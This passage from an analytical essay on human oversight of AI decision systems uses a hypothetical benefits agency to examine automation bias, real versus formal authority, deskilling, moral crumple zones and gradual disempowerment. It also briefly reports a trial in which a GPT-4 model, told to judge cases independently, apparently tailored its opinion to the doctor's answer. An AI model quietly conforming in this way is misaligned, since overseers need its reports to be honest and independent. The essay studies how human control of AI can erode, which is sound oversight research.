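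An organisation can also practise switching the system off. Ghanem recommends logged exercises that show whether someone can halt a system before harm occurs. The organisation would have little to compare its results with. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026), for example, proposes a protocol for stopping AI agents safely and a plan for testing it, but reports no working version and no measured delay. Pressing the switch would take the benefits agency seconds, so a more useful figure is how many cases a week its officers can then decide without the system.

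Completed reversals are the other measure of Rule C, but the count must be compared with the total number of mistakes. Forty reversals in a week could mean that officers corrected 40 of 50 mistakes or 40 of 300.

### Who appeals

The success rate of appeals is not an error rate, though the complaint about nH Predict treated it as one. Figures for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US public health insurance for older people, show how much the two can differ. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers refused 4.1 million of the nearly 53 million requests for prior authorisation they received that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The figures cover all refusals, whether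 or not software played a role.

Appeals therefore overturned about 9.3% of all refusals. If every overturned refusal was a mistake, the share of refusals that were mistakes could be anywhere from 9.3%, if every wrong refusal was appealed, to 97.8%, if every unappealed refusal was also wrong.

Very different error rates fit the same figures. Suppose 20% of refusals were wrong, and 46% of wrongly refused patients appealed but only 2.7% of the others did. If the appeals process always reached the right answer, about 81% of appeals would succeed. The result would be the same if 60% of refusals were wrong and the two groups appealed at rates of 15.5% and 5.5%.

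Patients appealed 7.5% of refusals in 2019 and, according to KFF, 11.5% in 2024. If only people with the strongest cases had appealed at first, the additional appeals should have been weaker, and the success rate should have dropped. It has hardly changed. In 2022, 83.2% of appeals succeeded, and KFF reports similar shares for the three years before. This suggests that many unchallenged refusals would be overturned on appeal, although the mix of treatments and patients may also have changed.

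A random sample would give stronger evidence than the trend. If experts reviewed 400 refusals that nobody appealed and found 60 (15%) wrong, the overall share of mistakes would be about 23%.

### A European standard for testing oversight

European standards bodies are writing a technical standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, to support the AI Act. The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft's public table of contents, lists a clause called "Testing for automation bias". The clause takes up less than a page, so it is unlikely to contain a full test protocol. Other clauses cover the time available to react and functions for overriding or reversing an output or bringing the system to a safe state. The full text of the requirements is behind a paywall.

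BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* explains that the standard is mainly for organisations, in any sector, that put AI systems on the market or into service. If a developer tests for automation bias before selling a system, the result will describe the people in that test, not how four officers at a benefits agency perform when they have 8.4 minutes per file.

The wording matters because once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, products that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. iTeh's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) notes this effect for a companion standard on logging. If the clause on automation bias turns out to be vague, a developer could gain this presumption without anyone having measured a catch rate. The final text could also arrive quickly, since ETUC (2025), the European trade union confederation, reports that the standards bodies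 agreed to let key AI standards skip the usual formal vote if the vote at the enquiry stage is positive.

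## Which requirement preserves real authority

A high catch rate on planted errors doesn't show how many of the week's 1,000 payments the officers actually decided. An officer who signs a recommendation without studying the file gives final approval but hasn't made a choice. Economists studied this gap between the right to decide and actual control in firms long before lawyers considered it in AI.

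*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior and a subordinate who must choose a project. The superior has formal authority, so she can always overrule him. Both can put effort into finding out what the possible projects are worth. She succeeds with probability E and he with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only he is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because choosing without information could turn out much worse. He then has real authority without the right to decide, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

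Suppose she is informed 30% of the time and he 80%. She decides in 30% of cases and he in 56% (0.7 × 0.8). In the other 14%, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

The model is about people, but it works as an analogy for the benefits agency. The system takes the subordinate's place and always produces a recommendation, so e is 1. If officers study only 10% of files well enough to decide them, the system decides the other 90%, or 900 payments a week, even though an officer signs every one.

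On this account, an informed officer who agrees with the system has as much real authority as one who overrides it. Aghion and Tirole mention that real authority could be measured by how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warn that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect to be rejected.

### Why officers stop looking

E tends to fall because, in the model, a superior gains little from investigating if her subordinate usually proposes what she would have chosen. Suppose a correct decision is worth €100 to the agency and a wrong one is worth nothing. If the system is right 95% of the time, approving everything brings in €95 per case on average, and studying a case adds at most €5. A review that takes 8.4 minutes of an officer's time costs €5.60 at €40 an hour, so an agency that counts only its own money won't pay for it. If the agency buys the system that is right 99% of the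 time, studying a case adds at most €1, which pays for 90 seconds of the officer's time.

The result changes if the claimant's loss counts too. If a wrong stop costs a claimant €2,000, a thorough review prevents an expected loss of €100 and is worth spending up to two and a half hours on. A law that made the agency compensate claimants in full would therefore give it a reason to inform its officers, without prescribing any steps.

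Workload and urgency also matter. In the model, a superior with more subordinates learns less about each one's work, and a superior with little time investigates only superficially. Aghion and Tirole think some overload is useful in a firm, because subordinates have more reason to show initiative when their boss is too busy to interfere. Software doesn't need this incentive, so the only benefit to an agency of overloading its officers is a smaller wage bill, and the agency loses control as a result.

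### What each rule changes in the model

Rule A determines who has formal authority but changes neither probability. Rule B is meant to raise E, but it does so only if officers inform themselves before they decide. An officer who works out the reason only when an inspector calls was still uninformed when the payment stopped.

Rule C resembles what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can reverse the decision at a cost. The superior then reverses only mistakes that cost her more than reversing them would. If reopening a case takes 40 minutes, or about €27 of staff time, an agency concerned only with money would not correct a wrongly withheld €20. Rule C has to either make reversal cheap enough that small mistakes get corrected too, or require the agency to correct them.

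Under Rule C, objections also give the officers information about the cases they review. Whether those cases include the system's mistakes matters more than what share of all cases the officers decide. If 150 claimants object, the officers decide 15% of cases, which works well if those objections cover all 50 wrong stops. If only 15 of the 50 wrongly stopped claimants object, along with 100 others, the officers decide 11.5% of cases and do not review the other 35 wrong stops.

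### Four conditions for effective oversight

Information is only part of what a reviewer needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that people oversee AI systems mainly to reduce risk. They argue that a person does this effectively only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power.** The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option".
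- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and carry it through. Someone who is exhausted, or whose job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander, may lack it.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk and gives suitable weight to other people's interests.

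Each condition can be met to varying degrees, and how much of it a reviewer needs depends on the job. The table shows how far each of the three rules would ensure these conditions at the benefits agency.

| Condition | Rule A: sign | Rule B: explain | Rule C: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Only if the officer may refuse to sign | No | Yes, until the harm is permanent |
| Epistemic access | No | Yes for the case, not for the system | Only where a claimant supplies evidence |
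| Self-control | No | No | No |
| Fitting intentions | No | No | No |

Understanding a system gives people little control over its decisions if they lack causal power. In Britain in 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but its members could not have changed the grades however well they understood the algorithm because, as EDPS notes, they had no power to change how Ofqual applied it.

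The last two rows are the same for every rule because none of the three regulates the officer's job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which four small groups of computer scientists and psychologists checked an AI system's grading. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to use what they knew about the system's weaknesses or focus on borderline grades. The workshops were meant to improve screen design and did not measure how many errors people caught, but they suggest that an officer who has to check all 1,000 files may soon stop trying.

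A rule can also damage the overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues note that people who must justify their decisions may take more care, but may also avoid overriding a system if doing so requires a report. If the agency asks for a written reason only when an officer keeps a payment running, agreeing with the system becomes the easy choice. Requiring a reason for either decision removes that difference but takes more time.

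### Experts who receive wrong advice

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior learns the truth whenever her investigation succeeds. Real reviewers may look at a case and still get it wrong because the AI's recommendation has influenced what they see.

In the best-known demonstration, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a standard category for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed that the suggestions on screen came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3%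 to 45.5%.

No real AI was involved, and a product that was wrong in 30% of cases would probably lose its users' trust. But another study of mammography readers suggests how such errors happen. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reader detected 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI's prompt missed them. Readers also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, so the prompt affected where they looked as well as what they concluded.

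Language models have the same effect on doctors who know about the danger. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

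Other results are more encouraging. In a crossover trial of an AI system for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 of these met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. That is 0.2% of all observations, but 10% of those in which the system was wrong. The second figure is the better measure of the pathologists' authority, because the first would be low whenever the system's errors were rare, even if reviewers usually accepted them.

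### Explanations that persuade

Showing officers how a system reached its result may not stop them from following its errors. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases of hospital patients. Advice from a systematically biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its prediction, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. A later review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

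Explanations may work better when they point to outside evidence that a person can check. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a language model assistant that cites medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They had 46 doctors in dermatology answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing the assistant's answer with its sources. The doctors judged whether the sources supported the assistant's answer and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

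Doctors who started with the right answer often gave it up when a source seemed to support the assistant's wrong one. They kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the sources were not assigned at random, so the questions with persuasive sources may also have been harder. Even so, the result is a problem for Rule B, because a doctor who abandoned a correct diagnosis after reading a guideline could explain the wrong one very well and cite the guideline.

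In Marta's case, the payslip protects the officer's authority because the system didn't choose it. Rule B therefore protects that authority better if the agency gives officers the whole file rather than only the documents the system cites.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports another trial, which tested warnings instead of explanations. In it, 72 doctors trained in using AI assessed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained deliberate errors in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true effect could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

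The light's color was based on the average rating of three other language models. The doctors may have thought harder when it turned red, or they may have trusted the light instead of ChatGPT. Patients benefit either way, but the doctors gain real authority only if they thought harder.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

A reviewer who has already reached a view can compare it with the system's. Aghion and Tirole make a similar point about timing. A superior can investigate at the same time as her subordinate, or wait for his report and build on it. Waiting saves effort, but she may then run out of time and have to accept his proposal. They give the example of thesis examiners who take no interest until the finished thesis arrives and then usually have to pass it.

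Sterz and colleagues describe early commitment as a possible protection against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer one sees. Recent experiments suggest it protects only partly. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and gave up a correct judgement in 38. They did so about equally often with and without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth when they had to hurry.

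Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see a customised GPT-4's opinion either before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw it first scored 85% and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone scored 87%, so neither arrangement clearly improved on it.

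That trial doesn't refute early commitment as a safeguard, because the researchers planted no errors, and people who readily follow advice will score well when it is mostly good. The researchers had told the model to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts unexpectedly suggested that it adjusted its supposedly independent opinion to what the doctor had written. An agency that wants two independent judgements therefore has to hide the officer's judgement from the system, as well as the system's from the officer.

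Early commitment also leaves evidence of who decided. Chanda and colleagues could count the 110 corrections and 23 reversals only because the doctors had answered first. If the agency's officers recorded their own view of each file, a manager could see how often the recommendation changed it.

### Bias that no single case reveals

Some faults are hard to see in a single file, however carefully a person studies it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that discriminated, and others with recommendations from one designed to be fair.

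EU Policy Lab (2025) reports that professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. The fair system reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. The professionals' own preferences may have influenced the result, and their decisions did not affect real job or loan applicants. But the result fits the task, because a manager who compares two applicants cannot see that the system ranks women lower on average. If both applicants are qualified, the manager could understand the recommendation, agree with it for good reasons and be free to reverse it, yet still pass on the discrimination.

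Finding such a fault requires comparing hundreds of decisions, which an officer who opens one file at a time can't do under Rule A, B or C.

### Losing the skill to disagree

The experiments so far have lasted an hour or two. A reviewer who relies on a system for months may lose the ability to work without it.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths, then used it on some days and not on others. They compared only examinations done without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, the rate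 was 22.4% of 648 patients, a relative drop of about a fifth. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with over 2,000 colonoscopies each.

This was an observational study, so factors other than loss of skill could explain the result. The patients before and after may have differed. The centres also did many more examinations in the second period (1,382, including those with AI), so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may have kept the skill but looked less intently because they had got used to help, in which case a reminder might restore their attention.

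In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own research that people whose assistant gave them direct answers came to rely on it more over time than people whose assistant helped them deliberate. When the assistant later gave wrong guidance, those given direct answers were less able to detect even obvious errors. He adds that productivity targets make this worse, because questioning the system takes an employee longer than accepting its answer.

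Loss of skill affects Rule C most. The rule guarantees officers the power to reverse a decision, but not the practice in judging files that they need to know when to reverse one. Loss of skill would also make it harder to find the staff needed to stop using the system altogether. Rule B at least requires officers to keep working with the evidence.

Rule C nevertheless gives officers the most authority in the cases that claimants dispute. An officer who hears Marta's objection has the payslip, the power to act on it and, if the agency reviews only disputed cases, 56 minutes to spend. When nobody objects, Rule C gives the officer nothing to decide, and only a version of Rule B that makes officers study the file beforehand would give them a decision to make. Under Rule A, the officer's authority depends on whether the manager allows time to read.

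### Blame without control

Koulu's warning about the moral crumple zone draws on Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In Elish's metaphor, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the plane. Accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes, which were real, but automation had also deprived them of the practice they needed when the autopilot disconnected.

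The fatal Uber crash in 2018 ended in a similar way. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable, while the test driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since police said she had been watching a television programme on a phone. But the company had given one person the dull job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself, and Sterz and colleagues use that kind of job to illustrate a lack of self-control.

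In their account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. These conditions help to explain why blame is unfair in a moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed despite lacking at least one of them. People in that position seem to notice what they lack. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants in a drone experiment who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally linked to a crash than those who had a meaningful choice.

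Under Rule A, having their name on a decision may give officers a reason to read the file, but this helps only if they have time to read it. Aghion and Tirole report a growing view among legal scholars that liability should take account of real authority, so that a parent company with few subsidiaries bears more liability for their actions than one with many. By the same reasoning, an officer who signs ten stops a week should bear more of the blame for a wrong one than an officer who signs 250, and the manager who set the workload should bear the rest.

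### Losing influence one acceptable step at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the worry from one workplace to a whole society. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't run without them. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so it has to keep enough of them content. If AI systems can do that work better and more cheaply, the government needs people less and has less reason to care what they want.

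This can happen without any AI system rebelling. Each organisation delegates a little more because the results improve or because its competitors have done the same. Losses in one area also weaken people in others. People who earn less from their work have less to spend and may have less political influence. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

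This could happen on a small scale at the benefits agency. In the first year, the system only puts files in order. In the second, it recommends which payments to stop. In the third, payments stop unless the claimant objects, and in the fourth, the system drafts the replies to objections. By the fifth year, it also proposes which kinds of evidence the agency should accept. Each step reduces errors, and the officers approve every step.

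An inspector might not notice a gradual loss of authority, because Rules A, B and C each compare single decisions with a fixed standard. Each year the decision log could be complete, the officers in the sample could explain their cases, and a test payment could come back on time. To see the loss, someone has to compare one year with another or look at who wrote the rules that the officers apply. One agency's records also wouldn't show that 20 others had bought the same system and now made the same mistakes.

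Rule A has one unexpected advantage. If no payment can stop without an officer's signature, the government still needs officers who are willing to sign. If a minister ordered something plainly cruel, the officers could refuse together and payments would continue. Rule C doesn't preserve that check, because payments stop whether or not anyone turns up for work. The check is weak, though, if the agency can replace four officers with one who signs everything.

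Critics can answer that people can delegate without losing influence. People already depend on banks, courts and power grids that they don't understand, and most are better off for it. AI may also give people influence they never had, for example when a language model helps a claimant write a good appeal that they could not have written alone. And the argument's most pessimistic conclusion holds only if AI systems replace people in nearly every role that gives them bargaining power, which is a much larger claim than saying that software can sort benefit files.

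People may also notice and push back. In August 2020, British students protested against Ofqual's grades, and the government returned to teachers' assessments four days after schools published the A-level results. The public brought about a change that the advisory group, which had no power, had not. The episode is less reassuring about gradual change, because hundreds of thousands of students got their grades on the same morning and could see that they had a common complaint, whereas claimants who lose their payments one at a time may never meet.

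Another objection is that the argument is hard to test. If every step towards disempowerment looks acceptable, almost any observation seems to fit the argument. Kulveit and colleagues accept that researchers need ways to measure human influence, but nobody has a good way to do this for a whole society. The argument is easier to test in a single agency. Each year, the agency could have its officers decide 100 old files with the system switched off and compare their accuracy with the year before. At 40 minutes per file, this would take about 67 hours. The agency could also record how many changes to its rules began with a person's proposal. If both figures held steady for five years while the system took on more of the work, that would count against the argument for that agency.
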